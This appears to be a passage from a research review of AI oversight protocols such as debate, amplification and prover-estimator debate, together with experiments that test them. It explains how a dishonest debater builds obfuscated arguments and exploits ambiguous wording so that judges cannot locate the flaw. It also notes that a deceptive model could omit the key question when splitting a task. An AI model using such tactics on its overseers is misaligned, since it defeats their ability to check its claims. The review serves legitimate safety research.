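Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two places at once. If a single requirement fails, a random check finds it one time in a hundred, so *q* is 0.99. If the person carries out 90% of checks correctly, a schedule must pass 332 checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad one below 5%. The guaranteed chance that a good schedule would pass that many checks is practically zero. Even a person who is right 99% of the time would need 302 checks, and a good schedule's guaranteed chance of passing them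 all would be only about 5%.

Small checks work much better when each one catches a large share of errors. Suppose an AI system has multiplied two large tables of numbers. A person could repeat the whole calculation or run five quick random tests, each of which catches a wrong result at least half the time. With the error rates assumed in the paper, the full calculation would accept a wrong result up to 6.2% of the time and a correct one at least 93.8% of the time. The five tests would accept a wrong result up to 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91.1% of the time.

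The advantage of splitting the work depends on how tiring the full calculation is. If the full calculation demands half as much attention as the paper first assumes, a judge doing it accepts only 3.4% of wrong results and at least 96.6% of correct ones, so splitting the work gains almost nothing. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them with people.

Measuring them would also be hard, because the guarantee requires *c* to hold whatever the AI system writes. A person who gets 95% of checks right in a trial might do much worse if the AI system gives accurate answers in a form that is easy to misread, and training against human judges could reward the AI system for writing that way.

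## Arguments whose flaw cannot be found efficiently

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out every step of her argument, and Bob finds a false step by redoing the work. Recursive debate saves most of this writing because Alice expands only the claims that Bob disputes. But Bob then has to know which sub-claim is false before anyone has worked out the details below it. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument in which Bob cannot identify the false sub-claim.

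### How people built such arguments

Researchers discovered the problem in OpenAI's debates about physics questions. The rules they had introduced against evasive debaters didn't help against one way of building an argument.

The dishonest debater starts with a wrong answer and looks for a related sub-claim that sounds like something an honest debater would say. The sub-claim should probably be true if the answer is right, and have about a 50% chance of being true even if the answer is wrong. The debater then claims that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends both claims in the same way. The debater is defending a truth if the sub-claim happens to be true, and otherwise gets to assume something false, which makes a wrong answer much easier to support. After many repetitions, both debaters know that the resulting tree of claims contains an error, but neither knows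 where.

Formal logic gives a simple example. Let F be a false statement, and let A be a statement that both debaters think is 50% likely to be true. The dishonest debater claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false, because A implies F if and only if A is false. The debater can use new 50% statements to split each claim into two more, and exactly one of the resulting four is false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims. Only one is false, and each is equally likely to be that one. A judge who examined one at random would find nothing wrong 99.9% of the time.

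An honest argument can look much like a flawed one to the judge. It can also be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest opponent can claim that it must have a flaw somewhere. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument in which almost every step they might check is correct, and the debaters disagree about whether a flaw is likely. Barnes and Christiano published two partly expanded honest arguments for comparison. One already had around 30 claims with less than half of its tree expanded. To side with the honest debater on a single claim, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

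An expert who knows the right answer may still be unable to find the flaw in an argument for a wrong one. Much of what experts know comes from experience with similar problems, which doesn't help them find the wrong step in an argument built in a completely different way. A commenter suggested debating whether the argument is of this suspicious kind. According to a reply, the expert's only reason for suspicion might be that the approach feels messy, which is hard to justify to a judge who has never solved such problems.

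Geoffrey Irving and others had already pointed out that playing a debate optimally might take too much computation. The new finding was that people could create such situations in ordinary language, apparently for every physics question in the experiments. But the experiments didn't measure how often the flaw really can't be found efficiently. When a commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "not systematically".

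### The factoring example

Suppose the question is whether a number with several hundred digits is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that it isn't prime without finding its factors, and there is no known fast method for finding them.

Dishonest Alice says that the number is prime. She picks a number *X* and claims both that the smaller factor isn't below *X* and that it isn't above *X*. Both debaters can run the quick primality test, so both know that one of these claims is false. If Bob could always tell which one, he could find the factor by having Alice split the remaining range repeatedly. This would take about a thousand rounds for a number of 2,048 binary digits. So Bob can't reliably pick the false claim unless he can factor the number.

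Barnes and Christiano use a similar example with the well-known number RSA-2048, but they don't think it would defeat a real debate. An honest debater could probably explain to the judge that the quick test is much easier to verify than a search for factors, so Bob's failure to find an error in Alice's search is little evidence that the search is correct. The physics arguments had no such obvious warning sign.

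*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explores a possible defence. Bob multiplies two primes of his own choosing and asks a fresh copy of Alice where the factors of the product lie. Bob knows the answer, so he can show that Alice only pretends she can answer such questions. This works only if Alice can't distinguish Bob's number from the one in the debate and Bob can make up questions whose answers he knows. The post gives cryptographic hash functions as a case where he can't. Such a function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input with a given output, so Bob can't prepare a question about such inputs together with its solution. A commenter also noted that Alice's copy could just say "I don't know". The reply conceded that nobody knew how to make this particular method work.

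### Why amplification has the same problem

Amplification has no dishonest debater, but the person or the human predictor can still split a question into parts that the model can't answer. For example, to find out whether the number is prime, someone might divide its possible factors into ten ranges and ask whether each range contains one. The model finds none and answers "no" ten times. At least eight of those answers are correct, but all ten together imply that the number is prime, and the main model then trains on this conclusion.

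According to a reply under *Debate update*, a bad amplification tree with a wrong answer can look just like a good tree with a right one. We can't always tell them apart without working through the whole tree, which is the work amplification was meant to avoid.

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify any conclusion supported by an argument that people could follow step by step, even if the argument was far too long to write down. They concluded that we can trust an argument only if we could find its flaws by checking random parts of it. This requires the argument to be either short enough or robust, meaning that it remains correct unless it has many flaws. They believe many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

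If the argument is short enough to check in full, they see no need for a complicated debate, because both sides can write out everything and a model trained to imitate a human can check every step. Barstad proposes something close to this. Argument-networks can therefore do without an opponent who knows where the flaw is, but only if the AI system can write the whole argument and the predictor is right about the one false node.

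### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives Bob an easier job. He no longer has to name the false sub-claim, and only says how likely each one is to be true. Alice is the *prover* and Bob is the *estimator*. The game goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question with a yes or a no, and Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
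3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims. This also determines his probability for each one separately.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities marks each sub-claim as true or false, and the aggregation rule turns the marks into a 1 (true) or a 0 (false) for the claim above. If Alice said "too low", she receives this result minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she receives the opposite amount. Bob loses whatever she gains.
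5. Alice chooses a sub-claim, ideally the one on which Bob is most wrong, and the game returns to step 2 with Bob's probability for that sub-claim.
6. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the random draw.

Alice also receives a small reward at the start if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer. The stakes grow each round so that an honest Alice who catches Bob late makes up for her earlier losses.

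Bob can now defeat the factoring argument without finding the factor. Suppose Alice claims that the smaller factor lies in none of ten ranges, and each range is equally likely to contain it. Bob says that exactly one of her ten claims is false and that it could be any of them. This gives each claim a probability of 90%, and gives a probability of zero to all ten being true. (If Bob could only state ten separate probabilities of 90%, treating them as independent would give a 35% chance that the number is prime, although Bob knows that it isn't.)

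For simplicity, suppose the next round is the last and a person can settle the claim about a single range. Alice picks a range and says that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten she is right and gains 0.1, and one time in ten she is wrong and loses 0.9. On average she gains nothing, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

### Why the argument has to be stable

Now suppose the number is prime and Alice is honest. A dishonest Bob can state the same probabilities as before. He is completely wrong about the main claim but only ten percentage points off on each range, so Alice gains only 0.1 by challenging one range. If each range splits into ten smaller ones, Bob can reduce his error to one percentage point in the next round.

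To prevent this, the theorem assumes *stability*. Consider any probabilities for the sub-claims that give each one a chance of at most ε of being marked wrongly. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the aggregation rule then gives the wrong answer with a probability of at most

ρ × ε.

In the factoring argument, an error of 10% on each of the ten ranges can make the final answer wrong with certainty, so ρ is 10. With a smaller ρ, Bob has to tell larger lies about the sub-claims to support a lie about the main claim. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round to match.

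If Alice can answer every question in her tree and every split is ρ-stable, honesty earns her an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) in a debate with *d* levels of splitting, whatever Bob does. For any strategy Alice uses, honest or not, Bob has a strategy that limits her average payoff to about 1/ρ^(*d*+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, so she earns less the more often she lies. This second result doesn't require stability or answerable sub-claims, so the method is safe to use even on arguments that turn out to be unstable.

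The proof builds this Bob gradually, starting with one who considers all combinations equally likely. If some test made from Alice's own abilities can tell Bob's probabilities from the truth, the probabilities are adjusted a little. This step is repeated until no such test remains, which takes a limited number of adjustments. Nobody could run this procedure, because every adjustment requires the true answers. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists, and training would still have to find him.

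This Bob may also need a lot of computation. The proof's bound grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims in each split. This factor is 512 for three sub-claims, about a billion for ten, and roughly 10^89 for 99 studies. A better proof might reduce it, but the present one is useful only if each claim splits into a few sub-claims.

The result has two further limits. First, the guarantee holds on average over many questions, so a developer can expect a trained Alice to be right on nearly all of them but can't tell from a single debate whether she was right that time. Second, the result describes a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds the best reply. A Bob who does well against one Alice may do badly against the next, so he has to keep learning as she changes. The paper therefore recommends updating Bob several times for each update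 to Alice.

The original version of the theorem also had an error. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found that its definition of stability didn't support the proof, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to tell a long true argument from a long false one, and prover-estimator debate only partly provides it. It removes the reward for the false argument, but if the true one is just as fragile, Alice can't earn much from it either. A developer would rather have a method that wrongly rejects arguments than one that wrongly accepts them. Still, an AI system that has the right answer and can split it into questions it can answer may be unable to convince anyone. The paper leaves open how many questions of practical interest have a stable argument.

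### Letting Bob object to a fragile argument

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and marks each one as true or false. Her marks must support her answer under the agreed aggregation rule, or she loses at once. Bob can then either show that the answer is too sensitive to errors in the marks, in which case Alice loses, or pick one sub-claim at random for the next round. At the bottom of the tree, a person judges the last question, and Alice wins if her answer matches the person's.

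Bob doesn't have to know which marks are wrong. He only has to understand how the answer depends on them.

The 99 studies show why this is often enough. If Alice falsely claims a majority by marking 66 of them as supporting the modelling assumption, at least 17 of those marks are wrong, so one random pick hits a wrong mark with a probability of at least 17/66. The fewer studies she marks, the lower Bob's chance may be:

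| Studies marked as supporting | Fewest wrong marks if the majority is false | Sensitivity | Bob's chance of picking a wrong mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 51 | 2 | 25.5 | 4% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 18% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |

In this example, the sensitivity is the number of marked studies divided by the smallest number of wrong marks that would change the answer. For other aggregation rules, Li and colleagues use a more general measure called *fractional block sensitivity*. If *f* is the aggregation rule and *z* is the list of Alice's marks, a *sensitive block* is a set *B* of sub-claims such that reversing all the marks in *B* changes the answer *f*(*z*). Any 17 of Alice's 66 studies form a sensitive block.

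We give each sensitive block *B* a weight *w*(*B*) of zero or more. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest possible value of

the sum of *w*(*B*) over all sensitive blocks,

provided that, for each sub-claim, the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1. Roughly speaking, it counts how many separate ways there are to overturn the answer, where blocks that overlap have to share.

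This is a linear program, a problem of finding the largest or smallest sum under limits that are also sums. Every linear program has a partner, its *dual*, and here the two have the same solution value. In the dual, we put the weights on the sub-claims instead. Sub-claim *i* gets a weight *t*(*i*) of zero or more, and we look for the smallest possible value of

*t*(1) + *t*(2) + … + *t*(*q*),

provided that the weights within every sensitive block add up to at least 1. With 66 studies marked as supporting, the best solution gives each of them a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 a weight of zero. Every sensitive block contains at least 17 of the 66, so its weights add up to at least 1, and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9.

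Bob's strategy also follows from the dual: he picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, which here means choosing evenly among the 66.

### Why Bob catches a lie

Suppose Alice's answer is wrong. We can assume the sensitivity of every split is at most ρ, since otherwise Bob objects and she loses. Reversing all her wrong marks would change the answer to the right one, so the wrong marks form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1, out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

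Alice must then defend a wrong answer in the next round, where the same reasoning applies. After *d* rounds, the probability that Bob has followed the error down to the person's question is at least 1/ρ^*d*.

For example, a tree with three levels in which every claim splits into 99 sub-claims has 99³ = 970,299 leaves. If the sensitivity is at most 4 at every level, one run catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/64. At that rate, 191 independent runs, each requiring one human judgment, would catch a lie at least 95% of the time. Repeating the debate does not harm an honest Alice who can answer everything, because she wins every run.

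That last condition is hard to meet, because an honest Alice who mispredicts one human judgment in a hundred will lose at least one of the 191 runs about 85% of the time. The developer could allow her a few losses, but a liar may lose only one run in 64, which is not much more often, so distinguishing the two would take many more runs.

A decomposition is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity at the true marks is at most ρ, so the new protocol covers the same kinds of argument as prover-estimator debate. But its guarantee applies to each question rather than to an average, and following the rules honestly is the best strategy for both sides, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. The robust computations for which Chen and colleagues found short proofs that need no opponent also have low sensitivity. If the result stays the same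 when any 1% of the answers are wrong, the sensitivity is at most about 100.

Correlated errors can even help Bob. If 40 of the 66 studies rely on one faulty survey, he has a 61% chance of picking one of them at random. This helps him only if the person judging that study can recognize that the survey is faulty.

### Long chains are the worst case

If the sensitivity limit is 4, Alice needs at least 66 studies that support the assumption. With exactly 65, the sensitivity is 65/16, slightly above 4, so she loses even though she is right and has a comfortable majority. The developer can raise the limit, but each lie then takes more runs to catch.

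The problem is much worse when every step of an argument must hold. Each step is then its own sensitive block, so an argument with 200 steps has a sensitivity of 200. Alice could avoid Bob's objection by repeatedly splitting the argument in half, since each split would have a sensitivity of only 2. But an argument with 1,024 steps takes ten such splits, which leaves Bob a 1/2^10 chance of reaching the flawed step, or one in 1,024, the same as if he had picked a step at random.

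Arguing that a chain is broken is much easier. Alice marks one step as false, and her answer depends only on that mark, so the sensitivity is 1.

These protocols therefore work well for conclusions with plenty of independent evidence, but badly for mathematical proofs and long technical derivations. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests requiring debaters to supply proofs that Lean can check for the mathematical parts of an argument, and having them debate only the parts that rest on uncertain evidence. This seems sensible, but it doesn't cover chains of reasoning in ordinary language, such as an argument that a new AI system is safe because each of 50 safeguards works. Li and colleagues reply that we should distrust any argument that relies on imprecise human judgments and fails if one of them is wrong. That is good advice when we can look for a better argument, but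 some true conclusions may not have one.

### The matching lower bound

Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do much better with the same information. Suppose every split in a tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ and no two leaves ask the same question. A checker who wants to be right with a probability of at least 1 − δ, whatever the human answers are, has to look up at least

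(1 − 2δ) × ρ^*d*

of them. With a sensitivity of 4, three levels and an error rate of 5%, that is 58 answers, compared with the 191 runs above. The checker may see the whole tree and discuss it with Alice at any length, but this doesn't lower the bound.

A checker who looks up few answers has to leave most of the tree unexamined. If the sensitivity is high, there is always some set of leaves that the checker is unlikely to look at and whose answers, if reversed, would change the verdict. The checker would usually see the same thing whether or not those answers were reversed.

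The bound is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, which needs only one human judgment for the same tree. The bound treats Bob and the judge as a single checker, so it also counts every human answer that Bob predicts for himself. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob may have to go through all 970,299 leaves before he can tell the judge where to look.

The bound applies only if human judgment is a black box, so that an answer to one question reveals nothing about the answer to any other. Li and colleagues conclude that theorists will have to give up this assumption to extend debate to more sensitive arguments. They doubt that anyone can know human judgment completely, as Shamir's proof would require, because that would essentially mean reading the code behind it. But partial knowledge might be enough, because real judgments are related. A person who rejects one study because of a faulty survey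 will presumably reject the other 39 that use it. Chen and colleagues' protocol for low-degree polynomials uses this kind of structure to reduce the number of questions it needs to one. So far, nobody has described a structure that human judgment actually has and that a protocol could use.

### Attempts with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters to play prover-estimator debate on questions from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test with long passages. Larger commercial models stood in for the human at the leaves. They trained the estimator to give more accurate probabilities and the prover on the game's rewards, updating the estimator five times for each update to the prover.

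Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The smallest estimator stayed at an accuracy of about 60%, and its prover hardly changed during training. Larger models didn't solve the problem. In a sample debate with the three-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator kept giving probabilities near 50% even though it had access to the passage.

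Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what reinforcement learning can teach a model. They may be right, and the existence of an equilibrium in theory doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. But their experiment can't distinguish this explanation from simpler ones. The models were very small by current standards, the verdicts at the leaves were noisy, and a prover that can't produce relevant sub-claims isn't playing the game the theory describes. Their trees were also shallow, and they didn't test any arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether the method prevents obfuscation.

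Li and colleagues report no experiments, and nobody seems to have tried their protocol on language models. The protocol might be easier to test because Bob's part is a calculation followed by a random choice, so only Alice would need training.

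## Experiments on splitting questions into checkable steps

The theorems assume that a question has a tree of subquestions whose leaves people can judge, and a rule that combines the answers correctly. Only experiments can show how often real questions have such a tree, and whether anyone can find it. Most of the experiments date from 2018 to 2021 and used people or early language models.

### People who each saw a fragment

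Amplification needs people who can do useful work on a small piece of a problem. In late 2018, 103 volunteer programmers tried this in a relay, using puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems. Each worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a typical problem. One of the simpler puzzles is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers.

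In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans report that the volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. The longest chain had 41 players and probably failed because of a mistake in one line of code, which no player found in a ten-minute turn. One player recalled spending a whole turn reading ten pages of notes. Turns went better when an earlier player had left a task that needed no knowledge of the rest of the problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

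Solving four out of 40 problems is weaker evidence against splitting than it seems. The volunteers worked 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and a single person might also have failed to solve some of the problems in that time. Goldhaber and Evans didn't make a rigorous comparison with people working alone, and most players had little practice. Each player in a relay also inherits the earlier players' unfinished work, whereas a decomposition tree should give each person a question that makes sense by itself.

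Ought (2020), a research organisation that had helped with the relay, ran a test in which people judged trees of arguments instead of producing them. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that counted against them. Each judge saw a single step of the tree and estimated how likely the claim there was to be true, given the evidence directly below it. This is close to what a reviewer would do in one of Barstad's argument-networks.

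A claim counted as true only if every step in its tree passed. At least four people judged each step, so Ought had to decide which rating to use (the lowest, the median or something in between) and how high it had to be for the step to pass.

The analysis covered 49 trees and 2,722 judgments. With the best settings, the larger trees, which had about four steps each, led to the right verdict on 69% of the claims. This meant accepting 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. However, Ought chose these settings after seeing the results. When it fitted the settings in the same way for judges who had seen no evidence, they scored 55%. The trees also led to the right verdict on 55% of the claims under a more ordinary rule, which required the median rating for each step to be above 75%.

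The best settings relied almost entirely on the most sceptical judge of each step. This fits Barstad's idea of giving extra weight to reviewers who are hard to fool, but 49 trees are too few to confirm it. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read. For most steps the average rating was above 50%, even when the claim was false.

Many of the mistakes came from missing evidence. For example, one false claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and nothing in the subclaims connected the excitement to the politics. The judges overlooked this gap, and the second expert couldn't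 point it out because the rules allowed only quotations, which can't show that evidence is missing.

True claims failed when the evidence was spread out. A critic may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without using a phrase that someone could quote as evidence. Short quotations could also mislead. In one review, the words "kids" and "brats" suggested that a group of activists were in high school, but the signs that they were immature adults were scattered through the text. Ought thought that larger trees and rebuttals in the expert's own words would help, but hadn't tried either.

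### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth thinks that anyone who has worked in a company could have predicted the result of the relay. He sees HCH as an enormous bureaucracy, and real bureaucracies work badly even though most of the people in them are trying to help. He also gives the example of a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer who knows the law. Together they will usually write a worse contract than an owner who is also an expert in contract law. This problem persists even though people have had good financial reasons to solve it for centuries. Wentworth accepts that some work, such as assembly-line work, splits well. But a method of oversight has to split nearly every problem it is given, and one subproblem that nobody can split may ruin the result.

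Wentworth presents this as a one-sided statement of intuition, and Rohin Shah gave several reasons why a tree of AI systems might do better than a company. Copies of one model have less reason to play office politics. A good procedure for dividing the work also has to be worked out only once, because the same model fills every position. Wentworth accepted the second point, but replied that if so much depends on the procedure, it should be central to the proposals and people should be testing it now. Wentworth was less persuaded by the first point, having worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared the same aims and still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

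Even when people in a large tree share the same aims, they pass upwards whatever seems most important and convincing. A persuasive false message from far down could therefore reach the top without anyone meaning to deceive.

We think a better reply is that the AI system, rather than the person, should find the decomposition. Debate and argument-networks work this way, so they need only the weak version of factored cognition. Wentworth's business examples are mostly about people dividing up work that nobody has done yet, so they count against amplification much more than against debate.

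But this reply doesn't explain the film review results. Knowing the answer evidently isn't enough to find a good way to split the question, since the experts there knew it and had read the whole text, and still often built trees that failed to convince the judges. Under one ordinary setting, the judges rejected 12 true claims, and Ought found that the experts' mistakes had contributed substantially to eight of those rejections.

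### Debates between people

In a debate, the expert who splits the argument also has an opponent. In 2019, Barnes and colleagues ran debates at OpenAI on questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. One question was whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. In the early free-form debates, even very capable judges who spent about an hour were not reliable.

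The rule that each round narrows to one disputed objection was meant to prevent evasion, but a dishonest debater could still frame the problem misleadingly. Each claim could then be true while the argument as a whole led to the wrong answer. An honest debater who only attacked this argument seemed to do worse than one who also offered their own. The researchers therefore made the rules symmetrical, with both debaters presenting arguments at the same time and then objecting to each other's.

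Narrow rounds also made it easier to exploit vague words, because a debater had only 250 characters for a claim and its supporting points. In one debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside, the dishonest debater argued as follows. When the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. This sounds reasonable, but "the iceberg" can mean two things:

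- If it means only the ice, its displacement does increase. But the air had been displacing water too, so the total may not have changed and the water needn't spill over.
- If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill over. But the displacement of the two together doesn't increase.

The dishonest debater could use the first meaning when the honest debater attacked the claim about displacement, and the second when the honest debater attacked the conclusion. The honest debater didn't have enough space to explain this switch to the judge.

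Cross-examination addressed this by letting the honest debater question copies of the opponent from an earlier round. For example, the honest debater can ask whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If the copies consistently say no, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If they consistently say yes, the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increases. If they give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Since people can't be copied, Barnes and colleagues suggested that human debaters return to the earlier round and replay the debate whenever one of them had changed an answer to suit the situation. This workaround depends on both debaters acting in good faith.

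Barnes and colleagues thought that cross-examination helped in several practical examples, but they gave no success rate for any version of the rules. Much of the testing took place within the team, and in at least one debate the same researcher argued both sides. The work is so far more useful as a catalogue of dishonest tactics than as evidence that the rules defeat them. None of the rules solved the problem of obfuscated arguments.

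### Summaries built from summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) split the task of summarising a novel into smaller summarising tasks. A simple program cut each book into passages. A version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, summarised each passage, then summarised groups of about ten to thirteen summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. People trained the model by writing summaries and by choosing the better of two. They didn't have to read whole books, and doing so would have made each training example more than 50 times as expensive.

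For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The best model received a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. Human summaries sometimes got these scores too, but the model's summaries were much worse on average, and many read like a list of events.

Splitting the text into passages caused some of the errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance. The model saw only the passage and wrote that he was asking for her hand in marriage. Wu and colleagues had tried to prevent such errors by giving the model summaries of the earlier passages, but a short summary may leave out a detail needed to understand a later passage.

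The people who rated the steps could easily miss an error like this. They compared each summary only with the text the model had received, which at the higher levels was other summaries. If a passage summary contained a false marriage proposal, a chapter summary that repeated it would look accurate. Errors built up in this way, and complete summaries scored lower than any of the individual steps. Training on the upper levels didn't solve the problem, since a model trained on the whole tree did only about as well as one trained on just the first group of passages and their combined summary.

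Other information was lost even though no one made a mistake. A novel may show resentment growing through dozens of small details, each too minor for a chapter summary. The book summary could then miss one of the main themes even if every chapter summary was good. Similarly, the summary of an early chapter in a mystery may omit a detail that turns out to matter only at the end. In these cases, no way of combining the chapter summaries can recover the missing information, because the summaries no longer contain it.

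Current models can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need this method for novels. But the same difficulty arises with a large body of research, because whoever summarises one experiment has to decide what to leave out before knowing the results of the others.

### A split that lost the question

A more recent experiment left the splitting to an AI system, as the reply to Wentworth recommends. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. For each question, the model listed subtasks, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. People had to answer the subtasks on which its confidence was below 80%, about one in five, and could correct the others. The model then combined everything into a final answer.

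Xu and colleagues tried this on questions that were hard for the model, and compared the results with those of people who had no help. They used 122 test questions in total, so each percentage below is based on only a few.

| Type of question | People without help | With subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that need several searches | 45% | 55% |
| Questions about a long story | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Very hard specialist questions | 0% | 18% |
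| Mixed reasoning puzzles | 28% | 26% |
| Graduate-level science | 50% | 8% |
| Is an AI tutor manipulating a user? | 57% | 0% |
| Is an AI agent secretly sabotaging its work? | 17% | 0% |
| Is an AI system spreading a false claim? | 100% | 0% |

The fact questions were the easiest to split. Someone can look up each fact separately and then compare them, for example to name a politician who took up one post in the year of one event and another in the year of a second. On these questions, the combination also beat the model alone, which scored 30%.

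The gain on stories is less impressive than it looks, because the model achieved exactly the same score alone. It was confident about almost every subtask, so people contributed very little. The gain on the specialist questions is only two more correct answers.

In the last three rows, the task was to say whether an AI system's behaviour was suspicious, and the method got every question wrong. In one conversation, an AI tutor giving gardening advice tried to get a user to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the question into ten subtasks on topics like weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. In another case, an AI agent moved money to an unauthorised account. The 14 subtasks covered topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and the model answered all of them with high confidence, so none went to a person. Neither list included a subtask on whether the AI system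 was behaving suspiciously.

A person who checked those subtasks one at a time might have found nothing wrong with any of them. The confidence scores wouldn't have helped either, because across the three sets of conversations the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. The model sometimes failed in a similar way on the reasoning puzzles. It translated each person's statement into formal logic with complete confidence, but left out the step of working out which statements could be true together.

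A stronger model with better instructions would probably avoid the gardening mistake. Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model to include the step that decides the answer, and a question about the AI system's behaviour when that is what matters. An opponent in a debate could also point out the missing question, if the rules allowed objections to how an argument is split. But a deceptive model could leave out the important question on purpose, and reviewers who see only single nodes would have trouble noticing.

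Splitting failed on the science questions for a different reason. Many required someone to consider several technical constraints at once, such as the symmetry of a molecule and the results of a laboratory measurement. The participants weren't specialists, and on some questions the model gave confident wrong answers to subtasks that no person had to answer. Splitting helped with some types of question but hurt at least as much on others, so over all 122 questions, about 26% of individual answers were right with subtasks, compared with 28% without help.

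### Steps that remain matters of judgment

A better split can add a missing subquestion, but someone still has to answer it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that most oversight methods assume one person can give a clear and correct judgment on every subtask. But experts may disagree on a subtask such as deciding how relevant an experiment is, and if they misjudge it, any safety assessment that relies on the experiment may be wrong.

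Work that looks routine also requires judgment. An AI system testing a new model for harmful behaviour can run the tests and count the failures, but it also has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situations and how to interpret ambiguous responses. A tree that records only the tests and the counts would leave these decisions unexamined. Bowkis and colleagues also consider letting an AI system pick out a few key papers so that people have less evidence to combine. The assessment would then depend on that system's judgment of which papers matter.

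This is an argument, not an experimental result, but the disagreement over the film reviews gives it some support. If people disagree widely about whether a few quotations support a claim about a film, they will probably also disagree about whether a safety experiment is relevant. Some of the disagreement over the reviews may have come from careless or inexperienced judges, and averaging their judgments or training them better could reduce it.

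A debate can sometimes reach a verdict even when people disagree. In one version of doubly-efficient debate, Alice only has to predict what share of people would say yes. But if 60% of experts think an experiment is relevant because they all learned the same mistaken theory, Alice can predict that share exactly and the debate will still reach the wrong conclusion.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods on questions that specialists can answer but non-specialists can't. Another option is to use finished research projects whose results are too recent for the model to have learned. Either test would show whether the pieces of a problem are easier to judge than the whole.

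### Which questions have split well

Splitting has succeeded most clearly on questions where someone can answer each part separately and knows in advance how to combine the answers. Examples include the computing puzzles in Christiano and colleagues' first test of amplification, and the searches for several facts. Splitting has worked badly when the answer depends on how the parts relate to each other, as with a theme that runs through a novel, the tone of a film review or a hidden purpose in a conversation. It has also failed when a part needed knowledge that neither the person nor the model had.

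## Experiments with human and AI judges of debates

The debates between people at OpenAI produced no success rates. In later experiments, researchers fixed the rules in advance and counted how often a judge chose the right answer. The debaters were mostly AI models that had already been trained and did not learn from the verdicts.

In most of these debates, each debater speaks a few times and the judge reads everything before deciding. In one recent experiment, a whole debate had at most 600 words, which leaves little room for an obfuscated argument. Recursive debate is for arguments far too long to read, so the judge sees one path through a tree of claims and accepts the rest without checking it. Short debates can show whether an opponent helps a judge tell right answers from wrong ones, which recursive debate also needs, but not whether debaters would find the false sub-claim in a large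 tree or whether a judge should trust the claims nobody disputed.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

In Irving and colleagues' 2018 game, a judge with a very limited view of images of digits classified them more accurately after debaters revealed information about them.

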